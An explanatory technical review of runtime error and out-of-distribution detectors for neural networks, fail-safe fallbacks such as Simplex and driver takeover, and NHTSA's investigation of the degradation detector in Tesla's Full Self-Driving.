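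- SelfChecker compares the class that each layer points to with the network's answer.
- DeepInfer starts from the condition that the output lies in an acceptable range and works backwards through the layers to conditions on the input. It then judges an answer by how many of those conditions the input violates.
- Prophecy learns rules about the neuron values that accompany right and wrong answers, and takes a vote across layers. Nobody had used it for this purpose before, so there were no earlier results to reproduce.

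SelfChecker passed its independent test, though its public files covered only one network, a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs that was wrong on 1,955 of 10,000 test images. The rerun caught 1,251 of these errors and raised 239 false alarms, almost exactly as the developers had reported. The error rate was 19.6% without SelfChecker and 8.3% among the answers it accepted. This is a substantial benefit for discarding 3% of the correct answers, but the network was weak.

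DeepInfer's developers tested it on 29 small networks that make predictions from tabular data about bank customers, borrowers, houses and patients. Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced the published results for the eight networks on houses and patients, but not for the other 21. They found that the developers had used separate scripts for different networks, that one script left out a branch of the code, and that others loaded results computed earlier. A second set of published results appeared to have the counts of right and wrong answers reversed, and the team gave up trying to reproduce them.

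DeepInfer crashed on images and SelfChecker crashed on tabular data, so the team had to modify both. Prophecy ran on all the data, but on the photographs it did hardly better than guessing until the team trained it on a balanced mixture of right and wrong answers. SelfChecker needed 32 minutes and roughly 40 GB of memory to prepare for the photographs. It then took about 0.14 seconds per test image on a server, four times as long as its developers had measured on a computer with a graphics card.

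Pinconschi and colleagues rank DeepInfer first on average, but the ranking is doubtful. They state that a tool should flag the cases a network gets wrong. One of the bank networks was wrong about 202 of 1,058 customers, but the published counts imply 648 such cases for DeepInfer and 538 for SelfChecker. The scores on tabular data therefore seem to measure something other than error detection. The counts from the successful rerun of SelfChecker do match the network's actual errors.

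### Comparison with plain confidence

The simplest detector is a threshold on the network's softmax confidence. It beat most of the methods meant to replace it in a much larger study than that of Pinconschi and colleagues, who left it out because earlier papers had found it unreliable.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers had made such comparisons nearly impossible. Four separate fields were working on detecting a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and its own set of methods to compare against. Most tested only on ordinary images, while work on OOD detection used only images of new classes. Few papers tested changes in between, such as blur, images from a different hospital or an unfamiliar breed of dog. Like Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues also object to scoring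 detectors by where an image came from when the stated aim is to catch wrong answers.

Comparing detectors by how well they rank a classifier's errors is also flawed because some methods change the classifier's training, and so change its errors. A method that made the classifier worse could score higher if the extra errors were easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of the classifier and detector together. It averages the error rate among accepted answers over every possible threshold for acceptance, so a lower score is better.

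In one published result, ConfidNet, a network that learns to predict another network's errors, beat the confidence score from Monte Carlo dropout at ranking errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and when the measure included that benefit, dropout came out ahead on ordinary images from both collections.

Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen scores on photographs of wildlife, household objects and house numbers, and on images of tissue samples. None beat softmax confidence, computed with or without dropout, across the whole range of realistic changes. The table shows average error rates among accepted answers for softmax confidence and for the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, then a leading OOD method. Both used a vision transformer, a type of large image network.

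| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with blur, noise and similar changes | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, with unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed with objects from another collection | 20.8% | 18.5% |

The distance was better only in the last row, where the objects belonged to new classes. OOD methods generally did better when the new images were very different in content and worse elsewhere. But confidence was not always best; ConfidNet, for example, did better on the tissue samples.

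The study also found no evidence that disagreement between several answers to the same image is a special sign that the image is unfamiliar. With 50 dropout runs per image, disagreement was generally no better at detecting unfamiliar images than other measures of uncertainty.

In earlier papers, rounding may have made the confidence score look worse than it is. Computers usually store the score with 32 bits, which rounds numbers very close to 1 to exactly 1. If the top raw score leads the next by 18 for one image and by 25 for another, both get a confidence of exactly 1, and the score can no longer rank one answer as safer than the other. On CIFAR-10, using 64 bits raised the chance of ranking a vision transformer's error below a correct answer from 86% to 95%. The change needs almost no extra computing, so beating only the 32-bit version is weak evidence that a new detector is an improvement.

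*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely find errors better than simple ones do. It also cites a medical image benchmark in which no score was best in all conditions.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). Their detector, CANARY, looks at variation in a network's internal values that does not affect its confidence, and measures whether that variation is typical of the class the network chose. Shin and Kim set it up using only ordinary images. In tests on changed images with five networks, it matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 cases, and it helped most where confidence did worst. If others can reproduce this, it will overturn the main finding of Jaeger and colleagues, but for now the result comes from the developers'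 own tests, and such results have often looked better than later ones.

### No detector for every unfamiliar input

Some of this unevenness is unavoidable. Suppose each input is a single number and the training examples are 0.21, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62. Every number from 0.2 to 0.7 might be familiar, or only numbers very close to those four might be, with gaps of unfamiliar numbers between them. A detector trained on these examples must classify 0.40 the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More examples would narrow the gaps but could never rule out smaller ones.

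*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of difficulty into a theorem. Let S be a set of n familiar training examples, and let A be a method that turns them into a detector, A(S). For a world D, meaning a pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources, let R_D(h) be the average loss from the mistakes that detector h makes there. Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

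E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every world D under consideration. The left side is the average gap between the detector that the method produces and the best one available. It has to shrink towards zero as the examples accumulate, whichever world the detector is in.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources is allowed, because the two sources may then produce some of the same inputs. Ruling out this overlap is not enough in general. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but only formally, since there are about 10^7398 possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang,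 Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for detectors scored by AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for detection, even if the number of training examples needed may depend on the distributions. The paper then shows that detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training examples fill the familiar region.

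Distance-based detectors such as DeepRoad's do something close to this and rely on the same assumption, which fails when fog changes an image only slightly. The number of examples needed also grows very quickly with the number of values that describe an input. Covering every combination of ten levels per value takes 1,000 examples for three values and ten billion for ten values. DeepRoad compressed each image to three values, which makes the region easier to fill with examples but also makes different scenes more likely to end up close together.

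These theorems apply to methods that must perform nearly as well as possible under all conditions. They don't rule out a detector that catches nearly two-thirds of the errors in the conditions a particular system meets, as SelfChecker did on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier than the worst case, which would explain why detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. An engineer who claims that a detector handles unexpected inputs should therefore be able to specify what kinds they assume it will meet.

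An input can be far from the training data, or make the network uncertain, without being out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues argue that bigger models, more data, scores that combine features with confidence, and training on sample outliers all fail to fix this mismatch.

### Guarantees that depend on the calibration data

Conformal prediction seems to offer a way round this, because it gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Engineers sort the scores of n held-out ordinary images from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position

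k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ε is again the target false alarm rate. With 999 images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If a new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top ten, above the threshold, is at most 1%.

The proof's only assumption is that a new image's score has an equal chance of landing at any rank. If fog raises every score, new images move towards the top of the ranking and the guarantee no longer applies. The image statistics in the runway experiment relied on the same assumption, though not on the conformal method, and they rejected 19% of the ordinary images of new runways. Pinconschi and colleagues likewise consider runtime checkers in general to be applicable mainly to inputs distributed like the training data.

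Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average false alarm rate across all inputs. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, an overall rate of 1% could mean 0.5% on clear images and 5.5% on foggy ones.

Like any threshold set on ordinary images, this one does not limit how many errors the detector misses. To set such a limit, engineers would have to calibrate on errors. With 99 labelled errors, they could set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the detector would miss at most 5% of new errors from the same source. But engineers worry most about errors they have not collected. Conformal prediction therefore helps keep a detector's behaviour predictable in conditions that engineers have already sampled, but it offers little protection when those conditions change.

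### Detection under deliberate attack

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting images altered by an attacker is closely linked to classifying them correctly. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier.

Suppose that a system with a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and for any altered image within ε of x, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. One can then build a classifier that never refuses to answer and is still right about any image y within ε/2 of x:

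1. Run the original system on y. If it accepts y, use its label, which is correct because y is within ε of x.
2. If it raises an alarm, search the images within ε/2 of y for one that the system accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is such an image.
3. Use the label of whatever image the search finds. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

The argument resembles the result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2 yields a system that can detect changes up to ε. Being able to raise an alarm therefore doubles the size of the changes a system can withstand, but it does not make the problem fundamentally easier.

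The main caveat is that step 2 searches an enormous number of images, which no practical method can do reliably for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. He offers the result as a way to check whether a claim is plausible.

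Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this check because their claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations of a certain size. By the theorem, this implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations half as large, when the best in existence reached 30%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and other researchers later defeated many of the detectors. Tramèr attributes this mainly to testing against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. By contrast, where researchers had mathematically proved how robust their systems were, the results for detection and classification matched the theorem to within about two percentage points.

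The same caution applies to SelfChecker++, which caught about 70% of the errors caused by a fixed set of attacks. But its developers, Xiao and colleagues, distinguish deliberate attacks from unintentional failures, in which the input comes from a different source than the training data. Tramèr's theorem is about the worst alteration within a given distance, and changes caused by weather aren't chosen to be the worst. A detector that a determined attacker could defeat may still catch most of the errors caused by a dirty lens. This argument is strong for a runway camera but weak for a malware filter, because some of the filter's inputs come from people trying to get past it.

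### Adding a detector of a different kind

If a chip's memory corrupts the numbers that make up a network, checking the camera image won't reveal the fault, because the image is still normal. *TERMon* (2026) describes a small circuit that compares eight quantities from the network's computation with their normal ranges. It caught harmful corruption in 88% of computations on average, and harmless corruption seldom set it off. But with the same strict limit on false alarms, it largely failed to detect unfamiliar images and successful attacks. A system exposed to both corruption and such inputs would need another detector as well.

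Merging several signals into one score can weaken a detector. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on a ten-class image network and found that adding distance from the training data to two confidence-based signals made the combined score worse at finding errors. The network's most common mistakes were confusing cats with dogs, and pictures of both resemble its training data.

Keeping the detectors separate avoids this problem, but each one adds false alarms. A simple test of a new detector is whether it flags a larger share of the errors the others missed than of the correct answers they accepted. On the ordinary runway images, adding the activation boxes to the other two detectors caught about 18% of the remaining errors and discarded 7% of the remaining correct answers. Adding the image statistics to the other two also caught about 18% of the remaining errors, but it discarded 18% of the remaining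 correct answers, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

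## What a fail-safe system does after an alarm

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer than using the network's answer. A safe action must exist, the system must be able to complete it in time, and the action must not depend on whatever has just failed.

A railway signal can turn red because a stationary train is usually safe. Aerospace systems cannot respond to a rejected answer by stopping, as Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), but designers can sometimes prepare another safe action in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by taking control and carrying out a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway can abandon its approach and climb, but only if it has fuel for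 another attempt.

A safe action can also take too long. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two cars with driver assistance on a closed track. On curves, the cars warned the driver only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane. The drivers were experienced and knew the test procedure but still needed at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering.

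Finally, the fallback action can depend on the part that failed. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) suggests that a self-driving car could stop at the side of the street when its network is too uncertain. If mud on the camera causes the uncertainty, and the car needs that camera to find the side of the street, the fallback fails too. Braking in the lane does not need the camera, but it leaves the car standing in traffic.

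### Refusing to answer

The simplest fallback is to withhold the answer. This works only if the system can manage without one for a while. For example, a car can reject an uncertain reading of a traffic sign if it then recognises the sign correctly in time to react. Meanwhile, it can consult map data or alert the driver.

Khokhar and colleagues use the term "fail-controlled classifier" for a classifier that can refuse in this way, and describe nine designs:

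- A self-checking classifier calculates how far to trust each of its own answers.
- A watchdog timer rejects an answer that takes an unusually long or short time to compute.
- An input processor checks the input, an output processor checks the answer, and a safety wrapper can check both, as well as the calculation in between.
- Recovery blocks try several classifiers in turn and use the first answer that passes its check.
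- Voting, weighted voting and stacking run several classifiers at once. The two voting designs accept an answer that has enough support, while stacking trains another classifier to combine the results.

These designs reject wrong answers, but they usually reject some right ones too. In one test, a classifier looked for attacks in records of computer network traffic. A safety wrapper cut its wrong answers from 12.3% of inputs to 2.5%, but it rejected 22.3% of inputs, and 56% of the rejected answers were correct. The same wrapper worked almost perfectly on data about air and oil leaks in a metro system, where it rejected nearly all of the 12.6% of inputs that the classifier got wrong and hardly any others.

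The choice of check also matters for image networks. Khokhar and colleagues tested one, DenseNet, on three collections of photographs. On average, an input check rejected 3% of images and let through wrong answers on 18%, while a confidence check rejected 33% and let through wrong answers on 5%.

A chain of backups cannot reject any input if its last member always gives a prediction. Khokhar and colleagues built two versions of recovery blocks for tabular data, identical except that one had an extra classifier at the end that never rejected an input. On kinds of input absent from training, the version without the extra classifier rejected between 48% and 98%, depending on the dataset, while the version with it rejected none.

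Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds by choosing an acceptable share of correct answers to reject on ordinary images. The table shows their results for a network that reads European traffic signs, converted to counts per 1,000 signs. The detector rejects a sign when the network's softmax confidence falls below the threshold.

| Correct answers the threshold may reject | Answers used | Wrong answers used | Correct answers rejected |
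|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 190 | 0 |
| 1% | 890 | 89 | about 9 |
| 10% | 750 | about 23 | about 83 |

The milder threshold removes about half of the errors and discards almost no correct answers. The stricter one removes most of the remaining errors, but discards about one correct answer for each additional error it catches.

A system can also send rejected inputs to a person, as Weiss and Tonella suggest for an online photo service. This works only if the person can judge the input better than the network and the task can wait for the reply. With the stricter threshold, the person would receive 250 of every 1,000 signs, and the network would have read about a third of those 250 correctly.

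The workload can rise sharply when conditions change. A threshold set in the same way rejected about 12% of ordinary handwritten digits and about 52% of artificially damaged ones. A team staffed for normal conditions would then receive more than four times as many images as it had planned for.

### Switching to a simpler component

A system that cannot wait for a person may need another component that can take over at once. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes such a design, known as the Simplex architecture. It combines two algorithms to get the features of the complex one and the safety of the simple one (Crenshaw, 2008). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

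For example, a system might sort lists with a fast new program that may contain faults. After each run, a short program checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the check, or the fast program takes too long, the system sorts the list with a slow, simple program that engineers have proved correct. The final result is therefore always correct, even when the fast program fails.

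Nobody can write such a check for the label on a traffic sign. Simplex systems that contain neural networks therefore often monitor the physical state of the machine, and switch while the simple controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. The state x consists of the angles of the rod and the arm, and the speeds at which they change. The researchers estimated the region of states from which a simple conventional controller can bring the rod back upright:

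xᵀPx < 1

A small neural network controls the pendulum's motor while the pendulum stays within a set region. A value calculated using P, a table of numbers derived from a model of the pendulum, is close to 0 when the pendulum is nearly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. When the value reaches 1, a simple controller takes over and keeps control until the value falls below 0.1. If both limits were the same, the system could switch rapidly back and forth between the controllers.

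A single bad command could still push the pendulum from inside the region to a state from which it cannot recover. To rule this out, the system would have to predict the next state before carrying out each command. Nesti and colleagues omitted this step because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

For a vehicle, the monitor can calculate every position the car could reach in the next few moments. *An Empirical Analysis* uses this method and switches to the safety controller if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or a place another vehicle could reach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the calculation has to fit within the computing time available at runtime.

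In a Simplex architecture, engineers need to verify the simple backup controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the complex controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

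The main drawback of Simplex is lower performance while the simple controller is running, since that controller may do no more than stop the machine. In the traditional design, the simple controller also keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version in that paper can return control to the network, and it also retrains the network to make it safer.

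A monitor of the physical state can miss an error that has not yet had a physical effect. If a car misreads a stop sign, its speed and distance from obstacles may look normal until another car crosses its path. A detector that examines the image or the network could raise the alarm earlier. Nesti and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of monitor in future work.

### Where the detector sits and what it shares

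A detector can work in series or in parallel with the network. In series, the detector checks the image first, and the network runs only if the image passes. If the detector takes 20 milliseconds and the network takes 50, an answer takes 70. In parallel, both receive the image at once, and a gate holds the network's answer until the detector finishes. An answer then takes 50 milliseconds, but the system needs enough computing power to run both together. A detector that uses the network's layers must wait for those layers to finish.

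Nesti and colleagues run the network and the monitor on one chip but separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the network under Linux, and the other runs the monitor and the simple controller. Only the second machine can operate the motor, so a command from the network has no effect unless that machine passes it on.

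The monitor runs every two milliseconds and also checks whether the network's output has arrived on time. The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the four-millisecond limit, so late output is a real possibility.

Isolation stops a crash or cyberattack from spreading, but it doesn't help if something both sides use fails. In a small wheeled rover that Nesti and colleagues also built, the network uses a camera and a laser distance sensor, while the monitor uses only the laser sensor. A dirty camera lens would affect only the network, but if the laser sensor failed to detect a wall, both would get wrong data. Losing power to the chip would also stop both. Separate computers would remove some of these shared weaknesses but would take up more space, weigh more and use more power.

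Components can also fail together without sharing any hardware. Khokhar and colleagues measured how often pairs of classifiers were wrong about the same input. Across three datasets, a decision tree classifier was wrong on 10.4% of inputs and a logistic regression classifier on 8.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.9% of inputs, but both were wrong on 6%. A backup trained on the same data as the network may therefore help little on the inputs where the system needs it most. For the same reason, engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two channels to estimate how often both will fail.

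The detector can also crash. If it sends a message only when it raises an alarm, a crashed detector looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, and the system goes on using the network unchecked. A safer design requires a new approval for each answer and starts the fallback when approvals stop, just as a railway relay drops when the current stops. Each approval must include the number of the image it refers to, so that the system does not accept an old approval from a frozen detector. The drawback is that every detector crash interrupts the service, even if the network is working correctly.

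### A time budget at 30 metres per second

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) covers a considerable distance between the first bad image and a complete stop. If v is the speed, a is the rate of braking, and the three times are those for detection, the alert and the driver's reaction, the distance is

D = v(t_detect + t_alert + t_react) + v²/(2a)

The reaction time in the table comes from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. The review defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious use of the steering wheel or brake, and reports an average of 2.72 seconds across studies. The other values are assumptions: the detector needs five images at ten a second, the alert takes 0.2 seconds, and the car brakes firmly on a dry road, slowing by six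 metres per second every second.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Driver's reaction | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Braking | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 8.4 s | 178 m |

The driver's reaction uses the most distance and is the least predictable part. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* found an average takeover time of 3.98 seconds, but the slowest driver took 16.3 seconds, during which the car in this example would travel 489 metres. On a road slippery enough to halve the rate of braking, the car would need 150 metres to brake instead of 75.

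A car that brakes by itself as soon as the detector raises an alarm needs only 90 metres to stop. This fallback requires little more than working brakes, but a false alarm on a fast road would make the car brake hard, and the driver behind may not react in time.

Slowing down is a milder fallback. At 20 metres per second, the same sequence of detection, alert, reaction and braking takes 102 metres instead of 178. The car could also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. A false alarm adds only 17 seconds for each kilometre driven at the lower speed, so a car can slow down after an alarm that would not justify a full stop. But this helps only if the network still works well enough to drive at the lower speed. Slowing down may make fog less dangerous, but it won't stop the car from hitting a wall that the network has classified as open road.

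### One alarm or several

A detector that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a low rate of false alarms can make it unusable. To act on fewer false alarms, a system can require alarms on several images first. In the invented example below, the detector flags 5% of good images and 90% of bad ones, and its mistakes on different images are independent.

| Rule for starting the fallback | False starts per hour | Chance of starting by the fifth bad image |
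|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1,700 | over 99.9% |
| Three alarms in a row | about 4 | 87% |
| Four alarms in the last five images | about 0.8 | 92% |
| Five alarms in a row | about 0.01 | 59% |

Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds, or six metres of travel at 30 metres per second. Waiting for five delays it by at least 0.4 seconds, or 12 metres. Responding when at least four of five images raise an alarm works better than requiring three alarms in a row, because it causes fewer unnecessary responses and is more likely to respond by the fifth bad image.

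In practice, false alarms will fall less steeply than this, because successive camera images are nearly identical. An odd shadow that sets off one false alarm will probably set off the next four as well. Engineers therefore have to measure the benefit of filtering on continuous recordings, because testing on separate photographs would greatly overstate it.

The system can also respond more strongly as alarms accumulate. After one alarm, a sign reader could ignore that image and wait for the next. After several, the car could slow down, and if the alarms continued, it could stop or prompt the driver to take over. According to Khokhar and colleagues, railway systems already do something similar with missing information, treating a component as faulty when it sends nothing for many cycles in a row. A classifier that can withhold an answer fits well into such a system, because a run of withheld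 answers will bring the train to a safe state.

### Handing control to a driver

The literature often gives a distracted driver seven seconds to take over. At 30 metres per second, the request comes 210 metres before the hazard. Firm braking takes 75 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.5 seconds. An average driver would manage this, but Liang and colleagues point out that the distribution of takeover times has a long tail of slow drivers. A warning time based on the average puts those drivers in danger. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about average times and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

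Drivers also need time to finish taking over after they first touch the controls. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button for manual driving and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. Drivers can hurry if they have to, but they may then drive worse. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven.

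Designers can shorten drivers' reaction times somewhat. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster when the request used sound or vibration, when they were not holding a phone or other device, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also reacted faster in more urgent situations, so times measured in relaxed conditions may overstate the delay in an emergency. However, many studies use simulators, and Liang and colleagues report that times in real cars can differ substantially.

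Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they reviewed, the suggested warning times ranged from five to 15 seconds and were on average six seconds longer than the average takeover time. At 30 metres per second, a 15-second warning has to come 450 metres before the hazard. This is feasible for a motorway exit or roadworks marked on a map, but much harder for a detector that judges the current camera image, because the image may become unusual only when the car is already in the fog. Stocco and colleagues required an alarm at least four seconds before a failure, but four seconds would also be too short for many drivers.

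Very early requests are also risky because drivers may mistake them for false alarms and not respond. Frequent false alarms give drivers even more reason to ignore requests. In the simulated drives by Stocco and colleagues, only 20% to 33% of one detector's alarms were correct, so a driver who assumed any given alarm was false would usually have been right. Filtering the alarms reduces this problem, and so does slowing the car without an alert when the evidence is weak.

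Handover to a driver works best when conditions worsen gradually or when the system can identify its limits in advance. In a sudden failure, the car has to start its own fallback, such as braking, while signaling the driver to take over. It must also be able to complete that fallback without the driver, because some drivers will respond too late or not at all.

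## Detection in products and in regulation

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates, but relies on a person to watch the road and take over when it cannot cope. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead, so Tesla added a detector for conditions such as glare and fog. A US investigation is examining whether that detector works well enough.

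### Tesla's degradation detector

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents that may be related.

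NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) traces Tesla's "degradation detection system" back to mid-2021, when the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Tesla released the system as a software update. It allegedly fails to recognise when visibility has degraded FSD's performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Stocco and colleagues required an alarm at least four seconds before a failure, so they would have counted an alert that late as a miss.

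Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector therefore failed on the same occasions as the network it was meant to supervise, which is when a detector is least useful, possibly because both depend on the cameras. A radar would have given the car a second source of information that glare does not affect. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but its request does not reveal what the document contains.

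The nine crashes do not show how often the detector misses bad visibility, because NHTSA started from crashes and would not have recorded a foggy drive on which the alert came in time. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in the company's data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Newsday wrote that Tesla had told regulators the three crashes would not have occurred. NHTSA's wording is safer to rely on, because an earlier alert prevents a crash only if the driver reacts in time. Even if Newsday's account is right, the update would not have changed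 the other six crashes.

In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance from glare. If that is right, the network can handle a low sun, and a detector that still flagged it would raise false alarms. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla to measure

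NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) requests most of what an engineer would need to evaluate the detector. It first defines "reduced visibility conditions" as those that the car cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because the car has wipers and headlights. The definition combines a written list of conditions with their effect on the network, so fog that FSD handles well would not count.

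For each condition in which FSD hands over control, NHTSA wants four intervals:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

The carmaker controls these parts of the time budget, and the driver's reaction time is added to them. NHTSA also asks what the car does in the meantime, such as braking, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It also asks what research Tesla has used to judge how quickly drivers intervene.

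The letter names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, Tesla has to give the threshold, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust. If the test examples resemble real roads, NHTSA could use these counts to calculate how many bad conditions the detector caught and how many of its alarms were correct, which it can't do from the crash reports.

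Several of NHTSA's questions concern the tradeoffs of reducing false alarms. The agency wants Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that follows, and each change's effect on missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reason is not public. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but the meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies found that people respond faster to requests that use sound or vibration. A detector could therefore protect people less well after such a change, even if its error rates stayed the same.

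NHTSA has treated unexpected braking, one kind of unnecessary intervention, more leniently. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the probe on the day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Unexpected braking can have causes other than a visibility detector, so the decision does not prove that this detector's false alarms are harmless, but it suggests that a carmaker should not assume they are as dangerous as misses.

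### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's defence is that the driver is responsible throughout. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* section of its manual warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance" and tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times. On this view, the detector is an extra aid, because a driver who is watching the road can see the fog without an alert and should not wait for one.

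NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that some drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to act. A driver who sees fog still cannot tell whether the software has lost track of the car in front. The agency also quotes public statements that conflict with the manual. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether that is accurate.

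The manual also leaves the operational design domain vague. It warns about fog but doesn't tell drivers to keep FSD off in it, and it gives no minimum visibility distance for using the system. A minimum would give the detector a specific threshold to check. Without one, Tesla, its drivers and NHTSA can disagree about when the detector should raise an alarm.

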